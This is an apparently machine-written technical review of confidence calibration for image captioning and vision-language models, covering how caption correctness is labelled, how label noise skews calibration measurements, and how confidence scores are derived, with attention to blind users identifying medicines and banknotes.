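# Confidence Calibration of Image Captioning and Vision-Language Models on Easy and Hard Images

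## What calibration means for a system that describes images

An image captioning system writes a sentence describing a photograph. Blind and low-vision people use such systems to find out, for example, which tin, banknote or medicine they are holding. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that captioned a photograph of a medication container as a "bottle of seasoning". The model assigned that caption high confidence, so a user who could not see the container would have had no warning that it was wrong.

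Every captioning model makes mistakes, and a confidence score is meant to indicate how far to trust a given caption. A system is calibrated when its scores match how often its captions are correct, so that about 80% of the captions it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

### Where the probabilities come from

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. First, a neural network called a visual encoder turns the pixels into a sequence of vectors known as visual tokens. In VLMs such as LLaVA, an open-source model, the visual tokens and the prompt's tokens enter a language model together (*DEX-AR*, 2026). The language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of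 each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

The system picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The captioning model in *Beyond Self-Attention* (2026) takes the most probable token each time and stops when it reaches a token that marks the end of the sequence. Other systems draw the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the probability of the whole text, given the visual tokens **v**, as a product over its tokens:

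p(t₁, …, tₙ | **v**) = p(t₁ | **v**) × p(t₂ | t₁, **v**) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, **v**)

Suppose a model has written "a bottle of" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "seasoning" as the next token, 0.25 to "pills" and the rest to other tokens. A system that takes the top token writes "seasoning", with a token probability of 0.6. Captioning models learn by raising the probability of reference captions that people wrote, so the 0.6 is closer to an estimate of how likely an annotator would be to write "seasoning" next, given these words and an image like this one. Nothing in the training makes it the probability that the bottle contains seasoning. Annotators mostly write true things, so the two probabilities are related, but how closely has to be measured.

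Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, face the same gap in models that control robots. A token probability applies to the robot's next movement, but the operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. They use the token probability to estimate the chance of task success and test experimentally whether that estimate is calibrated.

### The definition, and how to read it

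Confidence, in what follows, means a number from 0 to 1 attached to an output and read as the probability that the output is correct. Let *C* be the confidence, and let *Y* equal 1 when the output is correct and 0 when it is not. Perfect calibration, in the standard definition that Zollo and Zemel use, requires

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

When a model is calibrated, 80% of the captions with confidence 0.8 are correct, as are 30% of those at 0.3 and 95% of those at 0.95. A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than the observed share of correct outputs, for instance where only 60% of captions at 0.8 are correct. It is underconfident where its confidence is lower than that share.

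The idea of calibration came from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight of the fifteen forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so these forecasts were a little too low. The survey also quotes the UK Met Office's old explanation for the public that a dry day after an 80% forecast does not make the forecast wrong, because an 80% chance of rain is not a certainty. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

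Likewise, one bad caption of a pill bottle at high confidence does not prove that a model is overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the captions it gives at 90%, and some of those captions may describe medicine. Establishing overconfidence takes many captions, and Yu and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy over a whole validation set. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration "tells you how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". A manager who runs a captioning service for a million photographs can use that to plan for the expected number of errors, but it is much less useful to a person who needs to know whether the caption for one bottle is right.

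### Accuracy and discrimination

A calibrated system need not be accurate. For example, a model that gets 40% of its captions right is calibrated if it assigns each one a confidence of 0.4. Most users would prefer a model that gets 95% right, even if it always assigns 0.99 and is therefore slightly overconfident.

A calibrated score can still be uninformative. Suppose a weather forecaster works where rain falls on 30% of days, looks up that yearly average, and announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to show that calibration is a minimal requirement, since the forecasts are calibrated but give almost no information. *On Individual Risk* (2014) compares a similar forecaster, who always announces 50%, with one who has a crystal ball, announces only 0 or 1, and is right every day. Both are calibrated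 over the whole run of days.

The forecaster who uses the yearly average lacks discrimination, which *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) defines as how well a forecast distinguishes cases where an event happens from cases where it does not. For a captioning system, discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct captions above incorrect ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall.

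An example from Höltgen shows why confidence scores need to vary from case to case. Someone who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. If the forecast is 30% every day, that person carries an umbrella all year. Similarly, if a captioning system assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every photograph, any threshold its users choose will either pass all of its captions or block all of them.

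The table below compares three invented systems that are each right on 70 of the same 100 photographs.

| System | Confidence attached | Correct captions | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on all 100 | 70 | calibrated | none |
| B | 0.90 on 50 photographs, 0.50 on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | calibrated | some |
| C | 0.99 on 50 photographs, 0.80 on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | overconfident | same as B |

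System C looks the worst but is easy to repair. Replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.80 with 0.50 turns it into system B. No such replacement helps system A, which gives every caption the same score and so cannot separate good captions from bad ones. Weather forecasters distinguish calibration from the ability to separate cases because processing forecasts afterwards can in principle improve their calibration, whereas a system like A needs a different score.

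### Why captions are harder to calibrate than labels

Researchers developed most calibration theory for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. When a spam filter gives each of many messages a 70% chance of being spam, each message either is spam or isn't, so we can count whether about 70% of them are. Captions are harder to check this way for several reasons.

An image can have many correct captions. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one model captioned a photograph of a pill bottle "The back of a white bottle with black text", and another wrote that it was the back of a bottle of medicine with a white label. Both are correct. A model has to divide its probability among such wordings, so a token's low probability may reflect the number of good ways to continue the caption rather than uncertainty about the object.

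A caption also makes several claims at once. "A white bottle of aspirin, 100 mg, on a kitchen counter" can be right about the colour, the drug and the counter but wrong about the dose, so a single yes or no doesn't suit it. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) treats correctness as a matter of degree, on a scale such as 0 to 5. *LitCab* (2023) splits a paragraph into separate claims and gives each its own confidence and verdict. The problem has grown with newer models, whose captions are longer and more detailed. According to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), traditional rule-based measures of caption quality work poorly on these captions.

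An otherwise good answer can realistically contain a wrong dose. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports a diary study in which blind and low-vision participants asked an AI follow-up questions in 375 of 551 entries, including questions about medications and dosages. Of the answers to questions about text or graphics, 34.6% contained at least one hallucination, meaning content that the image did not support. The errors were subtle, comparable to confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

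A count of errors also leaves out how much harm each error could do. Yu and colleagues show a crumpled one-dollar bill that one model described as a twenty. The other model identified the bill correctly but wrongly added white to the colour of the rug underneath. Both captions contain an error, but only the first could cost the user money.

Höltgen explains that knowing how many predictions will fail helps only if every failure matters equally. Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 captions, of which 90 describe groceries and 10 describe medicines, and that 78 of the grocery captions and 2 of the medicine captions are correct. The system is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, because 80 of the 100 captions are correct, but it is right about only one medicine in five. To avoid this, Höltgen requires predictions to be calibrated separately on each set of outcomes that have the same value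 to the person deciding. For a captioning system, that means testing the medicine captions on their own, with enough labelled photographs of medicines to measure their calibration.

### Difficult images, unfamiliar images and silence

Image difficulty is how hard an image is to describe. Researchers either measure it using human annotators or set it by degrading a clean image by a known amount. Yu and colleagues use five annotators and count an image as easy if all five managed to caption it, medium if three or four did, and hard if only one or two did.

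Distribution shift is a difference between the images used for calibration and those the system is later used on. A test on one set of images supports conclusions only about similar images, and blind photographers' pictures differ a good deal from the clean images in the usual training sets. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four VLMs on product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model was right on 98% of the photographs without quality problems and on 75% of those with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar faults. If it had been calibrated on the good photographs and its confidence had stayed at 98% on the flawed ones, it would have been overconfident on them by 23 percentage points.

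Abstention means withholding a caption or a claim because the system's confidence in it is too low. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain. A system can reach almost any accuracy by answering rarely enough, provided its confidence discriminates well between correct and incorrect answers, so accuracy and answer rate should be reported together.

Existing products mostly handle doubt in cruder ways. *Using Be My AI*, the Be My Eyes help page for an app that describes photographs to blind users, says the app asks for another picture when it cannot get the information it needs from the first. Be My Eyes also tells users not to rely on the app for scanning medicines or reading dosages. This rule is sensible and requires no confidence score, but the diary study found people using AI for these purposes. Garg and colleagues note that most platforms offer blind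 users few aids for understanding errors, such as confidence rates or alternative descriptions.

### From single-purpose captioners to general models

The model that described a pill bottle as seasoning was AoANet (Attention on Attention Network), a dedicated captioner from 2019. According to Vo, engineers built systems of that generation for one task and trained them on relatively small datasets. AoANet's dataset held 39,000 images. Modern VLMs learn from millions or billions of image-text pairs gathered from the web and use a large language model to produce the text. Depending on the prompt, they can caption a photograph, answer questions about it or read out a label in it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Be My AI all run on models of this kind. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI captioning, and about three quarters used AI tools to identify products at least once a week.

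Measurements on AoANet and its contemporaries are therefore useful for identifying what kinds of failure to look for and which tests catch them, but not for judging how well calibrated a VLM of 2026 is. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) still finds that large VLMs frequently give incorrect answers with high certainty. It also points out that one overall confidence score does not distinguish between a VLM misreading the image and reading it correctly but reasoning badly from it, a problem that hardly arose with the older captioners.

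### The order of the work

Calibrating a captioning system, or checking another team's claim to have done so, requires following a certain order, because most steps use the result of an earlier one. First, someone must label each caption, or each claim within it, as correct or incorrect. Next, the system needs a confidence score for each one, from its token probabilities or another source. One can then use the labels and scores to measure calibration, usually by expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination, usually by AUROC, the probability that a random correct output has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. The next step is to test the system on hard, degraded and unfamiliar images. If the confidence is wrong, one corrects it using a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training, and measures again on other images.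 Finally, one decides below what confidence the system should not answer, and who or what should answer instead.

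## Deciding whether a caption is correct

A calibration test compares confidence with correctness, so its result depends on what the tester counts as correct. Researchers use several definitions, and these can disagree about the same sentence. Take the crumpled dollar bill from Yu and colleagues again. An annotator described it as "A crumpled and folded up one dollar bill". AoANet wrote "A twenty dollar bill laying on a red carpet", and the other model wrote "A one dollar bill laying on a red and white rug", where only the white is wrong. Applying five common definitions to both captions by hand gives these verdicts:

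| What gets a label | Where the label comes from | "A twenty dollar bill laying on a red carpet" | "A one dollar bill laying on a red and white rug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word | a program compares it with a reference caption | 3 of 9 correct | 5 of 11 correct |
| Each object | a program compares it with a list of annotated objects | no error found | no error found |
| The overall meaning | a similarity score and a cut-off | probably correct | probably correct |
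| Each claim | a person or a VLM looks at the image | 3 of 4 correct | 4 of 5 correct |
| The whole caption | people rate it from 1 to 5 | depends on the raters and the cut-off | depends on the raters and the cut-off |

None of these overall verdicts clearly separates the costly mistake from the harmless one.

### Matching words

Yu and colleagues label individual words as correct or incorrect using translation error rate (TER), a measure from machine translation. TER is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the caption into the reference caption, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. A caption word counts as correct if the edits neither delete nor replace it.

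Turning AoANet's caption into the annotator's takes seven edits: moving "dollar bill" to the end, replacing five of the six words then left between "A" and "dollar bill", and deleting the sixth. The reference has eight words, so the TER is 0.875, with "A", "dollar" and "bill" counted as correct. The other caption names the right denomination but also needs seven edits, so its TER is the same. It gets credit for "one" and also for "and", although "and" joins two colours in the caption and two kinds of creasing in the reference.

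Word matching therefore penalises true details that the annotator left out, such as the red carpet, and gives "twenty" the same weight as "laying". Some learned confidence estimators train on word-match labels, so their confidence scores can have the same faults.

Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing each caption with every available reference and keeping the best match. But their easy images have five references each, while their hard images have only one or two. A good caption of a hard image therefore has fewer chances to match, which lowers its measured accuracy and makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Annotators also disagree more about hard images, which makes a match even less likely. A fair comparison of calibration on easy and hard images using this method would have the same number of references for both.

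### Matching objects

Measures of word overlap can also score a caption that mentions an invented object above a correct one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model's caption said she was sitting on a bench, though there was no bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard overlap measure, while a correct caption scored 0.54.

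Their alternative, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), checks only whether the objects in a caption exist in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The objects come from a list of 80 types in MSCOCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs. A program puts each word of the caption into the singular and uses a list of synonyms to map it to one of these types, so that "player" becomes "person". It then looks for that type among the objects that annotators outlined in the image and those named in the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that both sources are necessary, because with only one the program counts some objects as hallucinated when they are in the image. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, for instance, and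 people writing captions leave many objects out.

For calibration, the useful output of CHAIR is its label for each object. *MetaToken* (2024) uses CHAIR to label every object in a caption as true or hallucinated.

CHAIR's list of 80 object types does not include money or carpets, so it counts the caption about the twenty as free of hallucination. Adding banknotes and carpets to the list would not help, because the photograph contains both. CHAIR accepts a wrong number, colour, denomination or dose as long as the object is there. It would also accept the "bottle of seasoning" that held pills, provided the annotations include a bottle. As *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains, CHAIR's synonym list maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all to "dog", which prevents false alarms but also means that a caption can name the wrong breed without penalty.

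CHAIR has more problems with long captions. *THRONE* (2024) points out that CHAIRₛ records only whether a caption contains a hallucination, so one invented object counts the same as ten. Researchers still use CHAIR on long text, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does with detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) tested CHAIR on captions averaging 58 words, with errors planted by the researchers. CHAIR found 8% of the wrong object words, and only 3% of the words it flagged were planted errors. Its short list of object types is probably part of the reason.

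### Matching meaning

"Water flowing" and "liquid pouring" can describe the same sound without sharing a word. To recognise such pairs, researchers use a neural network to turn each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is close to 1 when the network gives the sentences similar embeddings, and a caption counts as correct if its cosine with a reference caption is above a chosen cut-off.

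How a correct caption is defined can greatly change a calibration result, as an experiment on audio captions shows. In *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning*, Dunker, Menta and colleagues (2025) added a small network to an audio captioning model. The network uses the model's internal state to output a confidence for each token, and the average over the tokens is the caption's confidence. They trained the network to predict how similar in meaning a caption would be to its references, and tested it on 1,045 recordings of environmental sounds, each with five reference captions.

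They then scored the same captions and confidences under three definitions of correctness. Two require a similarity of at least 0.6 to the closest reference. One of these uses embeddings from CLAP, a network trained on paired sounds and text, and the other uses a general sentence model. The third requires a score above 0.25 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words.

| A caption is correct if | Share correct | ECE |
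|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 is above 0.25 | not reported | 0.504 |
| sentence-model similarity is at least 0.6 | 50.4% | 0.133 |
| CLAP similarity is at least 0.6 | 69.5% | 0.071 |

Dunker and colleagues conclude that similarity of meaning is a better foundation for calibration, but the confidences are identical in all three rows, so the improvement down the table comes entirely from the labels. The average confidence was 0.636, and ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Under the sentence model that gap is 0.636 − 0.504 = 0.132, which is nearly the whole ECE of 0.133. Under CLAP it is 0.059 out of 0.071. CLAP gives the best result mainly because the share of captions it marks correct is close to 63.6%. A cut-off stricter than 0.6, a value Dunker and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary", would mark fewer captions correct and make the same confidences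 look too high.

The confidences also carried little information about which captions were right. Under the CLAP definition, their Brier score was 0.212. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and a label of 0 or 1, so lower is better. The learned confidence did no better overall than giving every caption a confidence of 0.695, the fraction that were correct, which would also have scored 0.212 (0.695 × 0.305).

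The abstract compares the ECE of 0.071 with 0.488 for a baseline, but the baseline's confidence was fixed at 1.0 for every caption. Its ECE is therefore the share of its captions that were wrong, and the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated the model's own token probabilities were.

There is still a good case for labelling by meaning. Dunker and colleagues cite earlier work on audio captions in which sentence similarity reached 75.7% on a measure of agreement with human judgments, against 56–65% for word overlap. The lower ECE is not a reason to prefer the similarity label, because any sufficiently lenient label can lower the ECE of an overconfident model.

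Labelling by meaning does not always make calibration look better either. In *Resource-Efficient Reference-Free Evaluation of Audio Captions*, Mahfuz, Guo and Visser (2024) used the average token probability as the confidence and compared it with five graded measures of correctness. On one dataset, the ECE was 0.08 when GPT-4 judged the captions, 0.09 with sentence similarity, 0.31 with CLAP similarity and 0.42 with SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in two captions. The ECE was high with CLAP because the CLAP scores were higher than the model's confidence, which made the model look underconfident.

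Mahfuz and colleagues also note that CLAP only lightly penalizes confusions between things that sound alike, such as a whirring machine and a helicopter. For images, sentences about a one-dollar bill and a twenty-dollar bill are similar in almost everything but the denomination, so a caption with the wrong denomination would probably still score above a cut-off of 0.6, though that depends on the embedding model.

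### Judging claims one by one

Another approach is to split the caption into claims and check each one against the image. AoANet's caption makes four:

- The object is a dollar bill.
- The bill is a twenty.
- The bill is lying on a carpet.
- The carpet is red.

Only the second claim is false, so the caption is 75% correct. The caption with the white in the rug scores nearly the same, at 80%. Averaging the claims loses the advantage of separating them. If a team keeps them separate, "The bill is a twenty" has its own label and can have its own confidence, and the team can test calibration on denominations or doses alone.

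The measured accuracy depends on how one splits the caption into claims. If "The object is a twenty-dollar bill" is a single claim, the caption is right on two claims out of three. Datasets that label individual words need similar rules. In Park and colleagues' dataset, if an object is not in the image, only the word for the object counts as wrong, not the word for its colour. If the object is there but has the wrong colour, both words count as wrong. Two teams with different rules will get different accuracies, and so different calibration results, from the same captions.

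Labeling the claims in a caption does not catch omissions. A caption that correctly describes a medicine bottle but leaves out the dose has no false claims. Claims in the same caption are also not independent. When Rohrbach and colleagues prevented a model from naming an absent object, the rest of the sentence changed 47.3% of the time, and they saw cases where one invented object led to another. Fifty claims from one long caption are therefore weaker evidence about calibration than one claim from each of fifty captions.

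### Rating the whole caption

Human raters can take everything into account, including omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowd workers to score captions of 500 images by preference, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and averaged three workers' scores for each image. These scores correlated only weakly with three standard automatic measures, at 0.25 to 0.28. Adding CHAIR to each measure raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.32, so object errors explain some of what people dislike, but not much.

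Preference scores are awkward for calibration because they need a cut-off to separate correct captions from incorrect ones, and a score of 3 does not show what was wrong. Raters who can see the photograph might give the twenty-dollar caption a 3 because most of it is accurate. It would be more useful to ask them whether someone who could not see the image could safely act on the caption. The rug caption passes this test and the twenty-dollar caption fails it, which is the distinction a blind user needs.

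### How reliable are automatic labels?

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many teams now use a language model instead. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) needed claim labels to set limits on the rate of false claims. GPT-4o-mini split captions of birds, cars and dogs, and descriptions of invoices, into claims, and GPT-5.4 judged each claim. One human reviewer checked 372 claims from 50 images and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 86.0% of them.

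Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.71. By the usual convention this counts as substantial agreement, but the human and the model still disagreed on about 52 claims. Because only one person reviewed the claims, nobody can tell how many of those disagreements were the human's mistakes.

Labels of this quality may be good enough to show gross overconfidence in a system whose confidence is around 60%, but they are not good enough when confidence is near 99%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 claims a confidence of 0.99, and 990 of them are true. A labeller that gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong rejects 99 of the true claims and accepts one of the ten false ones. It reports 891 + 1 = 892 correct claims, so the model appears overconfident by almost 10 percentage points, even though 99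 of the 108 rejected claims are true.

In general, if the true accuracy is *a* and the labeller errs at random at a rate *e*, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With *e* at 10%, a true accuracy of 50% is still measured as 50%, but 80% is measured as 74% and 100% as 90%. Because no model can score above 90%, any well-calibrated confidence above that will look too high.

Labelling errors that are not random can instead hide overconfidence. Suppose 890 of the 1,000 claims are true, and the labeller's 100 mistakes are all false claims marked as correct. The labeller then marks 990 claims as correct, and a model that is overconfident by 10 points looks perfectly calibrated. This could happen if the labeller is also a VLM and misreads the same blurred digits as the model it is checking.

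If the errors are random, one can in principle solve the formula for *a*, the true accuracy. But the answer is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. For a measured accuracy of 89.2%, assuming *e* = 10% gives a true accuracy of 99%, while *e* = 9% gives 97.8%, which means more than twice as many false claims. A human check of 372 claims measures the rate of agreement only to within about 3.5 percentage points, and less precisely if the results for claims from the same image are correlated.

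Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested how random label errors affect their method, which uses labelled examples to choose how confident the system must be before it keeps a claim. When they flipped 15% of the labels, the share of responses in which the system withheld every claim rose from 25% to 77%. They warn that although random errors made the system too cautious, a systematic bias in the labels could make it too permissive. They also warn that their limits on false claims hold relative to the labels, not to human judgment.

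The practical remedy is to have people check a sample of the highest-confidence claims, including both those the labeller accepted and those it rejected. Checking only the rejections would miss mistakes that the labeller shares with the model being tested.

### What fine-grained labels cost

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give unusually specific figures for human labelling in *DetailVerifyBench*. They had Gemini-3-Pro write captions averaging over 200 words for 1,000 images, split equally among software screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Annotators corrected the errors without changing the other wording, and a program compared the two versions to identify the wrong tokens. The annotators cross-checked the work, and any batch scoring below 97% at the final inspection went back for revision.

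Checking a caption cost 12 yuan if it had no errors and 17 if it had any. Based on the share of captions with errors in each group, checking the whole set cost about 15,100 yuan, or roughly two US dollars per caption. That is affordable, but each error costs more to find when errors are rarer. The 576 errors in the poster captions cost under 6 yuan each to find, while the 69 in the nature photograph captions cost about 39 yuan each. Testing calibration near 99% confidence is similarly expensive because it means paying people to check many correct claims to find a few wrong ones.

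Models are not yet a substitute for this work. Wang and colleagues asked more than ten VLMs to mark the wrong tokens in captions, and the best F1 score was 0.13 out of 1. F1 combines the share of wrong tokens that were marked with the share of marked tokens that were wrong. GPT-5.4 found only 9% of the wrong tokens, although it agreed with a human on 86% of separate claims in the study by Atabuzzaman and colleagues. The tasks are very different, because in that study the model judged one short statement at a time and nearly half of the statements were false. Still, the gap suggests that a caption should be split into claims before a model checks it.

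Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to insert known mistakes into correct text, so they didn't have to search for errors. This gave them 155,953 labelled samples, far more than people could check at these prices. Crowd workers examined 300 of the samples and found that 91% of the marked mistakes were actually wrong.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones, though. When Wang and colleagues tested models on a version of their captions with planted errors, the F1 of GPT-5.4 rose from 0.07 to 0.45. The models ranked in much the same order on both versions, so planted errors are a cheap way to choose between checkers. They cannot show whether a captioning system is calibrated, because the people who build the dataset decide how many errors it contains. Measuring calibration requires labels on the system's own captions, and a team with a limited budget should have people first label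 the claims that could injure someone if wrong, such as the name and dose of a medicine.

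## Getting a confidence score from the model

Once the claims in a caption have labels, each claim needs a confidence score to compare with its label. VLMs do not output a single score for each claim, so teams derive one from the word probabilities, the model's internal state, or further questions to the model. These methods differ in how much computation and access they need. Some commercial services return only text, and others also return token probabilities. Reading the internal state requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

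| Source of confidence | What it reads | Cost beyond writing the caption | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the probabilities of the words in the caption | none | probabilities |
| Learned estimator | the model's internal state | training on labelled captions, then a small network | weights |
| Agreement among samples | several answers or captions for one image | one full generation per sample | text |
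| Probability of "Yes" | the model's reply when asked if a claim is true | one short computation per claim | probabilities |
| Altered image | the change in a word's probability when the image changes | one computation per altered image | probabilities |
| Stated confidence | a number the model writes | a few tokens | text |

### Token probabilities

Suppose a model captions a photograph "a white bottle of seasoning", with one token per word and these probabilities:

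| a | white | bottle | of | seasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Only the noun is doubtful. The three usual ways of turning the five numbers into one give very different results:

- The product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.32.
- The mean is 4.19 ÷ 5 = 0.84.
- The minimum is 0.40.

The product is the probability of the whole sentence, and it shrinks as captions get longer. A 20-word caption with a probability of 0.95 for every word has a product of 0.36, almost as low as the example, although none of its words is doubtful. Taking the *n*th root for a caption of *n* tokens removes most of this effect, and here the fifth root of 0.32 is 0.80. Many papers report the reciprocal of that root, known as perplexity, which is 1.25 here. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, write it as

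perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens, image)).

The mean can hide a doubtful word in a long caption. If "seasoning" has a probability of 0.40 and the other 19 words have 0.95 each, the mean is 0.92. The minimum is still 0.40, but it may reflect a choice of wording instead of doubt about the image. If the model had given "white" a probability of 0.30 because "small" and "plastic" would have been equally good, the minimum would have been 0.30.

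Another option is entropy, which uses the whole probability distribution at each position instead of only the chosen token's probability. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and larger when many tokens share it. Averaging entropy over the caption reduces the effect of individual uncertain words on the score, just as averaging probabilities does.

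If the team knows which word matters, it can use that word's probability alone. *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (Petryk, Darrell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with OFA, a captioning model. Each of about 6,500 captions came with a matching image and a similar one showing a different action, such as a person walking in water instead of swimming. The verb's probability was higher for the matching image in 89.5% of cases. A score for the whole caption, which OFA had learned to produce in pretraining, was higher for the matching image in 81.2% of cases.

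Averaging the probabilities of every token worked less well on Winoground, a test using pairs of captions with the same words in a different order ("a mug in some grass", "some grass in a mug"). It selected the right images in 27% of cases, a record for the test but barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Training a separate estimator

Petryk and colleagues also trained a second network to predict whether each word was correct. Their study predates today's general VLMs, but it clearly illustrates the whole procedure, from training labels to a usable threshold.

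They first trained OFA to caption about 80,000 MSCOCO images, then froze it and trained the estimator on other images. The labels came from human reference captions. For a reference such as "a dog sleeping", they gave OFA the first words, "a dog", and recorded the word it predicted next. The prediction counted as correct if it matched the next word of that reference or of any other reference with the same beginning. If the references continued with "sleeping", "asleep" and "laying", then "standing" would count as wrong, and so would "resting", even if it described the dog accurately.

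The estimator was a small Transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It took OFA's internal representations of the image and of the words before and after the predicted one, and returned a number between 0 and 1. The later words gave it an advantage over OFA's own probabilities, which depend only on the earlier ones.

To use the scores, Petryk and colleagues had OFA produce 25 candidate captions per image, ranked by overall probability. They then selected the first caption in which every MSCOCO object mentioned scored above a threshold. If all 25 failed, they used the top-ranked caption, though they point out that a system could withhold the caption instead. They set the threshold on separate images to keep as many correct objects as possible while ensuring that at least 99% of the objects above it were really there.

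On the standard test images, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 2.0% to 1.4%. The share of captions with at least one such object fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. A larger test on 20,252 images shows where the improvement came from:

| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Top caption | 2.79% | 1.78% |
| Top caption, with the estimator's data used to train OFA further | 2.20% | 1.38% |
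| Re-ranking by token probability | 1.81% | 1.24% |
| Re-ranking by the learned estimator | 1.74% | 1.17% |

Re-ranking by OFA's token probabilities, taking the minimum over each object's tokens, achieved over 90% of the reduction in bad captions, so the learned estimator added little for this model. It helped a smaller version of OFA more, cutting the share of bad captions from 2.47% to 2.05%. If a team already has token probabilities, training an estimator may not be worth the labelled data.

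Even with a target of 99%, slightly more than 1% of the objects in the final captions were hallucinated. One likely reason is that the system outputs the original caption when every candidate fails. The estimator also learned the habits of the annotators who wrote the reference captions. It rejected some captions that correctly mentioned a table, because annotators often leave tables out. In other cases it favoured a safer word, such as "vehicle" instead of "car".

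Petryk and colleagues note that the token probabilities were uncalibrated. The threshold still worked because this kind of threshold only needs scores that rank objects well.

A more recent estimator takes only the image as input. Tian and Shen (2026), in *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, used it to pick out the photographs that BLIP, another captioning model, describes well. They used 8,000 MSCOCO images with human captions to train a generative network that takes BLIP's representation of an image and produces plausible values for the mismatch between BLIP's caption and the human one. For a new image, the network generates 1,000 values, and the share below a cut-off is the estimated probability that the caption is good. At the same rate of wrong selections, this method found more well-captioned images than an earlier method based on a standard classifier. It took 333 seconds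 for the test images, while the classifier took almost no time.

The label is again the weak point. A caption was labeled good if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two sentences share in the same order, was above 0.3. The caption "A twenty dollar bill laying on a red carpet" shares "A", "dollar" and "bill" with the annotator's description of the one-dollar bill. The two sentences have 9 and 8 words, so the ROUGE-L score is 2 × 3 ÷ (9 + 8) = 0.35, and the caption would be labeled good despite the wrong denomination.

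### Agreement among repeated samples

Instead of looking inside the model, a team can run it several times with random sampling and see whether the answers agree. For short answers, the confidence is

agreement = number of samples that give the most common answer ÷ number of samples.

If seven out of ten runs identify a bottle's contents as seasoning and three as pills, the agreement on seasoning is 0.7. This method works with any service that returns text, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. The runs are independent, so a team with enough computing power can do them in parallel.

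Whole captions need a different comparison, because two samples rarely have the same wording. Semantic entropy, a method developed for language models, first groups the samples by meaning. A separate language model judges which sentences are equivalent, and the score is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where, in the simplest version, p(g) is the share of samples in group *g*. Ten captions with the same meaning give 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30 (using natural logarithms). These values are not probabilities. Tian and Shen convert them by fitting a logistic regression, a simple formula that maps a score to a probability, on labelled examples.

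For long captions, counting agreement claim by claim makes more sense. If a caption states a dose, a sample that gives a different dose contradicts that claim, while a sample that leaves out the dose is no evidence either way. Asking the model directly for the dose each time avoids these omissions.

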